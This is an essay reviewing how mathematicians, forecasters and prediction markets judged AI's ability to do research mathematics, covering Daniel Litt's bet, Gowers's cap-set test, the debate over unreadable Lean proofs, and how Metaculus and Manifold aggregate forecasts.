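By early 2025 language models knew more mathematics than any person. Litt thought a human with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good research, but the models weren't. They seemed to lack some abilities that mathematicians have, he recalled in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* in August 2026. Nobody could say exactly what was missing, so it was reasonable to expect that adding it would take years.

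In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from around the end of 2025, Litt also argued that most well-known open problems are probably hard. Very few well-known conjectures have turned out to have a short proof that everyone had missed, and mathematicians would presumably find more such proofs if they were common. If most of the open problems are hard, a machine that only applies known techniques would solve few of them.

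The unit distance proof of May 2026 weakened this argument. In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Litt gave two reasons why a famous problem might have a fairly short solution that nobody had found. Specialists might have settled too early on a belief about the answer, or the solution might need ideas from a field few of them knew. He suspected that mathematicians would soon discover quite a few more such problems.

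In July 2025, Litt listed some obstacles to good autonomous research in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted. They included long context, long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data. He allowed that some might be overcome soon or might already have been. He explained several of the obstacles in more detail in his later interview.

### Long tasks

Litt considered the length of research projects the biggest obstacle. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get about an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. At the end of 2025 he said that models couldn't do any task that takes a human six months. He didn't think AI needed a special ability for mathematics, so he expected it to produce good mathematical research at about the same time as it could complete software projects of that length.

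In 2026 AI solved problems on which people had spent far more than six months, but it didn't spend six months on them itself. Henry Yuen, for example, had spent a couple of years of graduate school studying how quickly two players' chance of winning every copy of a quantum game shrinks as they play more copies at once. He proved a weak answer in 2016 and left the strong one open. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem about a month before Astra's proof appeared, and the model didn't get far. Astra's proof started where Yuen's paper had stopped.

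Adamczewski and Bloom recorded how long Astra worked on open Erdős problems. Its two successes within the $300 limit took 15 and 16 hours. With more money, it also answered what is probably the oldest of Erdős's open questions, from 1931. The question concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets known before, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes. One successful attempt took 27 hours and another took 84.

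Scaffolds can also spread a task over many sessions. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that worked on the unit distance conjecture for 15 rounds, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round into the next. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. But the developers chose the problem after OpenAI had announced its result, so they knew that an AI could solve it.

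The Riemann hypothesis took longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarises a timeline from Alpöge that covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. That is closer to the kind of project Litt had in mind, but Alpöge was there to keep it on course. It therefore remains unclear whether AI could manage a six-month project alone, which Litt mistakenly assumed it would need to do.

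### New ideas

Litt said reasoning models could reliably apply well-known techniques, but he hadn't seen one invent a technique. He asked the models for ideas whenever he started on an open problem, and for deep problems he could recall perhaps none that seemed worth pursuing. He said he would change his mind if a model produced, for example, an interesting new definition, a new phenomenon (even if only conjectured) or a technique with no precursor in the literature. He also admitted that the boundary between old and new techniques is blurry, because a new one may just be a hundred old things put together, and that inventing one may mainly take time.

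In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers suggested a way to measure the difficulty of a proof. An expert is given a series of hints, each encoded as briefly as possible, until they can reconstruct the proof. If the hints take up *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible hint sequences.

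For the unit distance conjecture, "look for a counterexample" would be a one-bit hint, though a valuable one, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The next hint would point towards generalising Erdős's grid. Will Sawin suggested a third, to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping the size of the primes bounded. Gowers thought that even if the expert needed more hints, they would be fairly short in total. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, on how many different distances a set of points must have, would need quite a bit more hinting.

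This makes Litt's obstacle more precise by saying that AI could find proofs that need few hints but not those that need many. Gowers doubted that the limit would last even two years. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than expected. OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof in November confirmed his prediction within six months, although Alpöge supplied some of the hints for the Riemann proof.

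By December AI still hadn't built a theory that mathematicians used. Litt was right that models lacked this ability, but they could write a paper worthy of the *Annals* without it.

### Learning new objects

Litt thought people had a large advantage over AI models when a subject is new. A mathematician who meets a new object works through examples and special cases until it becomes familiar, which Litt calls making friends with it. His example was a new kind of space, called Gestalten, that the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing. A model can look up Scholze's paper, but Litt didn't think it could build intuitions about the spaces without further training. If every new object requires a new model, learning about one is enormously expensive.

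The evidence from 2026 is thin and mixed. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their AI agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but noted that the same library had made no difference in an earlier test on different conjectures. Models may get little from reading papers while they work, but it is equally possible that those conjectures, which concerned sequences of whole numbers, didn't require much reading.

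The Riemann proof suggests otherwise. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had published on October 6. Claude had probably not seen it in training, so the two seem to have learned to use a new tool and applied it to a very hard problem within six weeks. But Alpöge says that he guided Claude to the right setting, so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model alone can learn to work with something like Gestalten.

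### Proofs that hold up

A long proof fails if any essential step is wrong. If a model gets each page right 90% of the time, the chance that a 25-page proof has no mistakes is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. At 98% per page, it is only about 60%. Models also make bad proofs harder to spot. Litt counted 12 or 13 papers about the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, posted in September and October 2025. All but one were nonsense and, judging by the style, written by language models. Litt used to spot such nonsense in ten seconds, but these papers took him minutes.

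The calculation changes if the system can find its own mistakes and try again, because it then needs only one correct version of each page. Lean makes this possible. In Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, a proof counted only if a separate Lean checker accepted it, so Astra's failures could not be counted as successes. Lean can also check very long proofs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the Riemann proof's 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

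AI overcame this obstacle more completely than the others, at least where Lean has the necessary definitions. Where Lean lacks them, a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, because it must first formalize pages of background. AI proofs written without Lean were much better than in 2025 but still needed checking.

### Cost

Litt and Besiroglu estimated that an *Annals* paper by a human mathematician costs about $100,000 to produce, and used that as the limit in their bet. An AI that needed millions of dollars per paper could produce good mathematics without replacing many mathematicians.

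OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten results of August 2026 cost roughly $2,000. That figure makes the model look better than it should because it leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten as a selection.

Adamczewski and Bloom's cost figures include failed attempts. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000. Across all their attempts, including further ones with larger budgets, they spent more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures Astra solved. Bloom had chosen only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, a somewhat lower bar than the *Annals*. The cost of solving the remaining 63 conjectures is unknown, since all 172 completed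 attempts on 56 of them failed.

So by the autumn of 2026, cost was not an obstacle for the problems that AI could solve. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is estimated to have cost millions of dollars, is an exception, but it settled a Millennium problem, which few *Annals* papers do.

### The bet with Besiroglu

On March 9, 2025, Litt posted a thread making fun of exaggerated claims about AI. In the discussion that followed, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, proposed a bet. Besiroglu staked $250 on AI producing *Annals*-level papers by 2030, and Litt would pay $750 if it did.

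Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, set out the terms of the bet on Manifold, where people trade on questions with play money. The best models of March 2030 had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who would be the judge, explained that the ability had to be repeatable, so a single lucky counterexample wouldn't be enough, but an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably would. Because judging his own bet gave him a conflict of interest, he said that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the situation was unclear.

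Let *p* be the probability that AI meets the terms. Litt gains $250 with probability 1 − p and loses $750 with probability *p*, so his average gain in dollars is

250(1 − p) − 750p = 250 − 1,000p.

This is zero when *p* is 25%, the break-even probability. Litt's expected gain would have been $50 if he thought the chance was 20%, $200 at 5%, and $240 at 1%. He would accept the bet in all three cases, so accepting it shows only that his estimate was below 25%, assuming he cared about the money. He did say at the time that AI was "quite unlikely" to produce such a paper on its own, and quite likely to be involved in one.

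By the end of 2025 he had given a clearer estimate, telling Epoch AI that 25% felt a little low, though he based this mainly on "vibes".

### What the market thought

Manifold's users were more optimistic. Besiroglu's market stood at 63% in October 2025, had dipped to 56% by December, and was back at 63% in April 2026. The first autonomous solutions to Erdős problems, in January, therefore barely moved it, perhaps because the traders had already expected them.

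In the comments, one trader put the chance in single digits because models kept making serious mistakes on anything non-standard and would have to go more than 25 pages without one. The same trader wondered whether a complete integration with Lean might solve this, and it largely did. Another, encouraged by AlphaEvolve, suggested that an AI might find a construction that mathematicians thought impossible and then write a paper on its implications, which is roughly what happened with the unit distance result.

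A third trader worked out what a "yes" would imply. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so matching its output at $100,000 per paper would cost $4 million. The trader guessed that a hundred times that output would be worth more than all the mathematics people do in a year. It would cost $400 million, which AI companies could easily afford, and they would presumably also use such a system to improve AI itself. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AI can turn money into good papers indefinitely. The 172 attempts without a success suggest that AI would run short of problems it could solve before the money ran out.

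### Conceding early

In February 2026, about eleven months after making the bet, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose it. AI had by then settled only a few minor Erdős questions. His estimate of the chance that he would lose had risen from around 25% to more than 50% within a few months, well before AI produced a result that he found exciting in itself.

He conceded in August, within days of OpenAI announcing its ten results. He told Be Giant that AI still hadn't met the terms but that he expected it to very soon. The bet was about number theory, and the ten results were mostly about groups, codes, graphs and computational complexity. The unit distance proof used number theory to answer a question in geometry, and was also the kind of single counterexample that Litt had excluded.

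Howlett described Claude's paper on the zeros of the zeta function, also from August, as AI's first major advance on the distribution of the primes. OpenAI's October release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which would be an *Annals*-level result by any standard. If the company found it without mathematical guidance and for less than $100,000, AI probably met the terms then, more than three years early. The full Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence that AI met the terms, because Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying "I guided us to the right situation", which sounds like the detailed guidance that they forbid.

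If October 2026 counts as a "yes", Litt's original estimate, which was below 25%, has a Brier score of at least 0.56. The market's 63% scores 0.14.

### Litt's other forecasts

| Forecast, around the end of 2025 | Period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely: AI settles many mildly interesting conjectures autonomously | By late 2026 | Correct |
| Very likely: AI has advantages over people in many areas of mathematics | By about 2040 to 2045 | Already true of proving theorems, not yet of research as a whole |
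| AI solves no Millennium problem autonomously | By about 2035 | Wrong, unless the dispute over Navier–Stokes rules that proof out |
| 15%: somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis | By about 2035 | Proved in November 2026; Brier score 0.72 |

Litt counted a conjecture as mildly interesting if somebody had stated it in print and really cared about it, and if someone had ideally spent at least a few hours on it. In August 2025 he found it strange that AI hadn't already solved more of these. The Erdős solutions of January 2026 meet his standard, but there is a better example. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI proved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried to prove several times. Brian had classed it as moderately interesting and planned to write up the solution for publication. Litt's forecast was correct but fairly safe, since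 he thought it might already have come true.

The forecasts for later dates were much too slow. Litt also said that an open problem about the symmetry group M23 would probably be solved by a Manhattan Project, meaning a substantial share of the roughly $200 million the US government spends on mathematics each year. A few people working with AI solved it in August 2026.

In a single interview, Litt forecast the next year well but the next decade badly. He could base his forecast for the coming year on what models could already almost do. About longer forecasts, he joked that AI forecasters say five years when they mean soon, and that anything longer can mean never.

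### Breadth in place of skill

Litt's explanation is that he expected models to do mathematics more as people do. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any *Annals* paper. In August 2026 he thought this was "definitely not true", because the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. In his view, the models still lacked many human skills but were so far beyond people in other ways that they could do without those skills. He also said that some of the missing abilities had been easier to acquire than he had expected.

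The unit distance proof fits this explanation well. Bloom argued in the paper by Alon and colleagues that to find it, a person would have had to spend serious time on the conjecture, try to disprove it although Erdős believed it, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid, and know the right part of number theory. Few people, if any, met all four conditions. Jacob Tsimerman came close. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems and had thought of letting them grow more complicated, but found the idea too daunting to pursue. He suggested that AI can keep working on such a construction for longer without being overwhelmed.

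Litt had nearly reached this explanation before the bet went wrong. In the interview with Epoch AI, he pointed out that someone with limited knowledge often has to discover an intermediate result that a model can recall from the literature it has memorised. He took this as a reason to discount high scores on tests of known mathematics. But the same advantage helps with unsolved problems if most of what their solutions require has already been published.

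Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because the models of early 2025 had it too. Something else improved, probably the models' ability to sustain a long argument. The evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came from better reasoning and how much from finding problems for which breadth was enough.

### Four mathematicians in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI asked Tao, Gowers, their fellow Fields medallist Richard Borcherds, and the olympiad mathematics expert Evan Chen when AI might automate most mathematical research. All four thought it was possible in principle.

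Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people in about ten years. He was confident that it wouldn't happen within a year and almost certain that it would within a hundred, so he took the geometric mean of the two. He distrusted mathematicians who said that AI would never really understand their subject, because strong chess players had once told him the same about chess computers, which kept getting better. Chess is only one precedent, but it kept him from assuming there was a barrier. By late 2026, about eight years before his date, AI had arguably overtaken people at solving well-posed problems, though the forecast was still open for research as a whole. He also expected a short phase in which people and AI would find proofs together, before human help started to make the results worse. People and AI did find proofs together, but human help was still valuable on the Riemann hypothesis.

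Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, and said people would first need a lot of experience working with it. He was wrong about proving theorems, since within about two years OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one attempt. He could still be right about automating most of research, because his forecast runs to 2027 or 2028. He allowed that a Manhattan Project for mathematics might achieve full automation within a decade. He also expected that in around five years mathematicians would be able to explain a proof to a computer that helped formalize it, but AI could already do this by 2026.

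His main reason for doubt was that AI couldn't learn from a failed attempt. Mathematicians publish their best proofs of their best theorems, so the training data leaves out the stupid things that graduate students try and the advice that follows. Chen added that some specialised fields have very little training material, and Tao estimated that it could be as little as a dozen relevant papers. The interviewees suggested recording mathematicians at work or generating data with proof checkers. Epoch AI suggested that developers could also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for success, to train it to notice and fix its own mistakes. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, was already trained this way. None of the four had raised this method, though it probably did the most to reduce the weakness they had correctly identified.

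Chen expected language models to be "really, really good" at suggesting new conjectures, though he gave no date in the published account. He argued that they could compare ideas from the entire literature, whereas people have to go to conferences and hope to come across a connection. But a year later, Litt listed conjecturing among the hardest tasks for AI. The evidence up to December 2026 favours Litt, since almost all of the year's big results answered questions that people had posed. However, OpenAI and others mostly asked their models to solve problems, so Chen's idea had hardly had a fair test.

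Gowers gave no date either, though he expected AI to eventually be able to do everything a mathematician does. He imagined the computer as a test tube in which a mathematician shakes up a problem to see what comes out, which fits giving a model 4,000 problems with one prompt each. He also thought AI could take over techniques that are routine only for people with expertise in some corner of mathematics. The unit distance proof worked in much this way, using number systems familiar to number theorists but to hardly anyone who studied distances between points.

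## The view that AI would miss what matters most in mathematics

Some mathematicians and philosophers thought the argument about when AI would prove important theorems left out the main point. They believed that people do mathematics to understand things, and that a solved problem is valuable mostly for what people learn while solving it. William Thurston, whose ideas about geometry led to the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, wrote in 2010 that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". He thought even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered less for what it states than for the mathematics people developed while trying to prove it.

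David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to start a machine-learning company, gives an example in his spring 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. One of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. One of these definitions later helped him make his reputation by settling a well-known conjecture, but he considers the definitions the better work. He also quotes Peter Scholze, who spent months finding a name for one new concept and another two or three years finding its exact definition. Scholze found this far harder than the proofs.

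In the past, people could rarely settle a big conjecture without finding ideas that others could use, so counting theorems was a fair way to measure understanding. Bessis argues that AI breaks this link, because a system that connects existing results quickly enough could prove the theorems without adding many concepts. Experts can check how far this is true by reading the AI proofs.

### Cannot, has not, should not count

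"AI doesn't do real mathematics" can mean at least three things. It can be a prediction that AI cannot build a theory, which one example would refute. It can be a report that AI has not built a theory yet, which was true or false on the day someone made it. It can also be a view about what mathematics is for, such as that a proof nobody understands should not count as mathematics. Unlike the prediction and the report, this view can't be scored, because no theorem can refute it.

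Very few of the well-known holders of this view said that AI cannot do research mathematics. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, has argued in essays that mathematics is a human practice with its own purposes, which producing theorems faster doesn't necessarily serve. This is a judgment about value, with no date by which it could be checked.

Joel David Hamkins, a logician at the University of Notre Dame, said early in 2026 that language models had helped him very little. There is no reason to doubt his account of his own experience, but it was a poor guide to the field as a whole, because other mathematicians were already getting useful proofs from AI that January. Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, gave a more detailed report in August. Models mostly helped him write code and search the literature, which had never taken up much of his time.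 He thought some of his conversations with them had begun to improve his understanding of mathematics that year, though only slightly. This is only one person's impression, but it is about understanding, which the number of solved problems doesn't directly measure.

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, the August essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, rated models far below experienced academics. It divided AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and said that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Its authors expected this to change "sooner rather than later", but wouldn't say whether that meant months, years or decades. Their low rating was out of date for proving theorems within three months, but the remark about frameworks was still true in December.

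On October 5, 2026, the day before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Jeremy Avigad, who works on formal proof at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* that AI's solutions so far all came from "cobbling together available techniques". He suggested that this might continue because developers train models by rewarding attempts that end in success. When Bernhard Riemann proposed a new way of thinking about curved spaces in the 1850s, the benefits were spread over many fields and took decades to appear, so no training scheme could have rewarded his choices. This is a good argument that AI won't learn to make such choices directly, but a weaker one that it won't be able to make them, since Riemann made them without being rewarded for their later use in relativity.

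### What Bessis expected

Bessis made several checkable forecasts, and they were not pessimistic about theorem proving. He expected that if the First Proof organisers released another ten questions of similar difficulty a year later, the leading AI companies would solve them all. The second set came within months, and AI solved seven of the ten. The forecast is still open because its deadline of early 2027 has not passed and the new questions may have been harder.

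He also expected AI to do very well by exploiting what he called the Overhang, the problems that someone could solve by connecting published results. He had come across it himself when he found that his most original idea was essentially the same as a construction in a distant field. He guessed that the Overhang was "absolutely gigantic". His forecast anticipated the unit distance proof in May and much of what followed, and is probably the best prediction anyone in this group made.

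To show what might go wrong, he imagined an AI lab spending a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a Lean proof of 2 million lines within a year. He said he didn't expect exactly this. The real proof arrived in November, so the scenario's timing was about right, but the proof was 17 million lines long.

Bessis also quotes Terence Tao's forecast that within a decade AI could do much of what mathematicians spend their time on, and that people would then find this work hadn't been the most important part. Much of the first prediction came true within the year. The second is a value judgment, though a survey could show whether mathematicians came to share it.

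### Gowers on counterexamples

Timothy Gowers gave the most careful account of what AI had not yet done, although he was not a sceptic. In May, he had raised his estimate of the models considerably in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), after one produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help from him.

On August 12, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding an example or counterexample. He listed the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and two of OpenAI's ten results. One of those two gave the first known group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that finite permutations cannot approximate it. The other concerns a party at which every pair of guests has one of *k* relationships.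 OpenAI's model showed that the largest number of guests one can invite, without any three all sharing the same relationship, grows faster than exponentially in *k*.

Counterexamples are harder to define than they seem. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond a certain point is the sum of three primes. Formally, his theorem is a statement that such a point exists, but nobody would call the point an example. Gowers therefore doubted that models are especially good at statements about existence. He thought it more likely that they do well wherever it helps to know a lot and try many things until one works, which is how people find some kinds of examples.

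He thought they still lacked a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. Without one, a very large search is impossible even for a computer. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often said it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times with no progress. Like Tao in 2024, he saw an obstacle in the fact that published proofs leave out dead ends. Models also need a nose less than people do, because they can tolerate more wasted effort.

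Gowers thought models might acquire this ability within a year or two. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticised other coverage for misrepresenting him as a sceptic twice in three weeks.

His description was accurate in August but out of date within two months. OpenAI's September result on Navier–Stokes still fitted it, because a flow that blows up is an example. But the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November were theorems, as was a result that Aaronson (2026) described on November 25 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and many experts believed that the best possible method would need only about n². OpenAI proved that the true exponent is 9/4. Proving that no method does better requires ruling out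 every possible faster method, which is very different from finding a counterexample.

### The cap-set test

Gowers said he would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one found a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem resembles the card game Set, which has 81 cards, each with four features that have three options. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. With *n* features there are 3ⁿ cards, and the problem asks how large such a collection can be. Before 2016 the best upper limit was only slightly below 3ⁿ/n, so with 1,000 features the collection might have included about one card in a thousand. Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach then found a new method for a related problem, and within weeks Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt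 used it to lower the limit to about 2.756ⁿ, which is less than one card in 10³⁶ when there are 1,000 features.

The proof takes only a few pages. Tao's version, written soon afterwards, uses one polynomial of degree 2n to test whether three cards form a set. Each term has a part for each of the three cards, and at least one of those parts has degree 2n/3 or less. There are only about 2.756ⁿ possible parts of such low degree, and a collection without a set can have at most three times that many cards.

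Gowers noted that the proof far surpassed the earlier bounds, that its method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of activity followed as people learned what the technique could do. He added that the method should seem natural in hindsight and be hard to find by accident. The test depends on what surprises Gowers, so only he can make the final judgment, but other experts' reactions give some idea of how close AI came.

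### Whether the autumn results pass

The quasi-Riemann proof clearly surpassed what came before, and further work followed quickly. Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (October 12, 2026) used the strategy of a recent AI-era result to rule out zeros of the Dedekind zeta function of every number field in a strip of width 1/6,000. The earlier result covered only a special family of number fields, with a strip of width 1/1,000,000. An AI system generated Thorner's proofs and verified them in Lean.

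The method was less novel, because the proof combined known ideas. Quanta Magazine reported that it relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered. That sounds somewhat more like the Overhang than like the cap-set proof, though the cap-set proof also had precedents. In 2008, Zeev Dvir had used polynomials to solve another problem about finite spaces in a few pages.

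A less famous result from the October release looks closer to the cap-set proof. Landau–Siegel zeros are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of certain relatives of Riemann's zeta function. If they existed, the primes would behave very strangely. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had tried for decades to rule them out. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that OpenAI's model had done so and that mathematicians had then raced to simplify the proof. Tao called a version by Ben Green of Oxford "particularly elegant", and Kevin Barreto got another down to three pages. Much the same happened with the cap-set problem in 2016, when a short proof of something specialists had failed to prove for decades was followed by a rush of new versions. It is not clear how unfamiliar the central idea of the model's proof was. AI was also partly responsible for the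 rush to simplify it, since Green found his version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra and said that he claimed no human originality.

According to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, if a polynomial of degree *d* in on/off variables always has a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies a reasonable amount, then at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it, however many variables there are. The proof shows that this influence is at least about 1/d⁶. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential entry in the data, then the next, and soon predict what a quantum computer would answer on most inputs.

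*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof into four main steps and connects each to existing work. This makes the method look less alien, but it's weak evidence that the idea was unoriginal, since a good exposition would do the same for almost any proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thought that people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. That doesn't show that the idea was unoriginal either, because people did find the cap-set proof.

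The strongest claim of novelty came from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems even slightly better than known methods do. OpenAI's October release included a proof. In texts sent that night and quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also called this "alien craziness" and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. So the method may be very new but not yet beautiful. First impressions are a poor guide here, though. Avigad quotes Felix Klein recalling that Riemann's lecture on geometry seemed "dark and difficult to understand" to young mathematicians, who later admired its clarity.

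None of these results had clearly passed Gowers's test by early December. The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros came closest in brevity and in its effect on other mathematicians, and the Unique Games proof came closest in strangeness. The November proofs were too recent to judge. Tao ranked the Riemann proof the least digested of the three results announced on November 20. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

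### Whether an unreadable proof counts

In *After Math* (2026), published four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that fully solving a problem requires both a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which contains ideas that experts can grasp and use. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that there is a danger in offering ideas without a complete proof. Thurston once published a major insight this way, and critics complained that it blocked other people's work.

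After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede applied the same standard in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They stress that a proof lets mathematicians check a result for themselves, at least in principle. With 17 million lines of Lean, they have to trust software.

Calling the Lean proof "empty" seems too strong, since experts have started to explain it. Mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and they came to accept the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. The Lean proof also turned hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis into theorems, whether or not anyone follows the argument. It therefore counts as settling the question, though not yet as an explanation.

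Bessis has a more practical objection. When Math, Inc. formalized a sphere-packing proof, the code lacked the clean, general definitions that would let others build on it. The people who had been formalizing the same theorem for years then had little reason to tidy up the code, because Math, Inc. had already received the credit. Bessis expected formal mathematics to split into a library that people understand and a much larger pile of results that they know to be true but don't understand.

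The events of October support part of this view. Huiberts (2026) argued in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, and that ideas don't enter the canon until someone fixes the exposition. OpenAI had left that job to others, but people were willing to do it. Later that month, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite the papers in *oai-math-revised*.

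AI has also helped mathematicians understand proofs. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine that he seldom reads AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, fills in the details himself and asks it questions when he gets stuck. Blanc and colleagues also used AI in preparing their exposition. An unreadable proof can therefore become readable within weeks. Anyone who predicted that AI would supply answers but no help in understanding them was wrong.

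### Whether the bar moved

A common reply to all these arguments is that critics raise the bar after each success. The sequence of objections does look suspicious. In January the objection was that models were little help, in August that they mostly found counterexamples, in early October that they only combined known techniques, and in November that their proof was unreadable.

The charge fails for most of the individual authors, since the objections changed mostly because different people were making them. Bessis wrote in the spring, before any of the year's famous results, that unintelligible proofs add little to mathematics, and he cites his own book from about five years earlier, which makes a similar case about understanding. De Toffoli and Duede published their standard ten weeks before the Riemann proof. Gowers named his test in August and had not changed it to exclude anything. The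 complaint about counterexamples was also older than his essay. Experts told Scientific American in May that a proof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample.

The charge is fairer when applied to the profession. For generations mathematicians gave the best jobs and prizes to those who proved the hardest theorems, and G. H. Hardy dismissed exposition as work for second-rate minds. Bessis admits that emphasising understanding now looks like an excuse. He suggested a ten-level scale for mathematical intelligence, like the scales for self-driving cars. To be much use, his scale would have had to exist before the results came in.

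Several of the group's claims still await a test.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may master problem solving long before it builds concepts well (Bessis) | Consistent with events so far | A definition or theory from AI that mathematicians widely adopt |
| AI will produce new frameworks "sooner rather than later" (*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*) | Open, and too vague to fail soon | The same event, with a date attached |
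| Models lack a nose for promising directions (Gowers) | Weaker after October, but not directly tested | His proposed experiment, which gives specially designed problems to models partly shielded from the literature |
| Rewarding only success may miss higher-level strategy (Avigad) | Open | A research programme chosen by AI that proves fruitful years later |
| Proofs that people can't understand add little to mathematics (Bessis) | Too early to say | Whether later work uses the ideas in the Riemann proof or only its conclusion |

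## What forecasting platforms and expert surveys predicted

Averaging many people's forecasts cancels out any errors caused by individual temperament or experience, but only if some forecasts are too early and others too late. Between 2016 and 2025, forecasting websites and survey teams asked thousands of AI researchers, practised forecasters and members of the public when AI would prove important theorems or settle famous problems. Most of the predicted dates were years or decades too late.

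### How a crowd's opinion becomes a number

On Metaculus, forecasters answer a "when" question by entering a probability curve over possible dates. The site combines everyone's latest curves and reports the date at which the combined curve reaches 50%. An old forecast loses weight as newer ones arrive, which happens slowly on a question that few people visit. Forecasters earn points for accuracy and can see the crowd's figure before they answer.

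On Manifold, the forecast probability is the price of a "yes" share, which pays one unit of play money if the event happens. A price of 0.19 means a 19% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders buy from an automatic pool of shares. In a simple version of the pool, the number of "yes" shares times the number of "no" shares stays constant, and the price of "yes" is the fraction of shares in the pool that are "no" shares.

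Suppose the pool holds 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, so the price is 50%. A trader who pays 50 units adds 50 shares of each kind, then takes out "yes" shares until the product of the two counts is back to 10,000. That leaves 150 "no" shares and about 67 "yes" shares, which puts the price at 69%. Traders who disagreed would push the price back in a busy market, but a single small bet can set the price in a quiet market for months.

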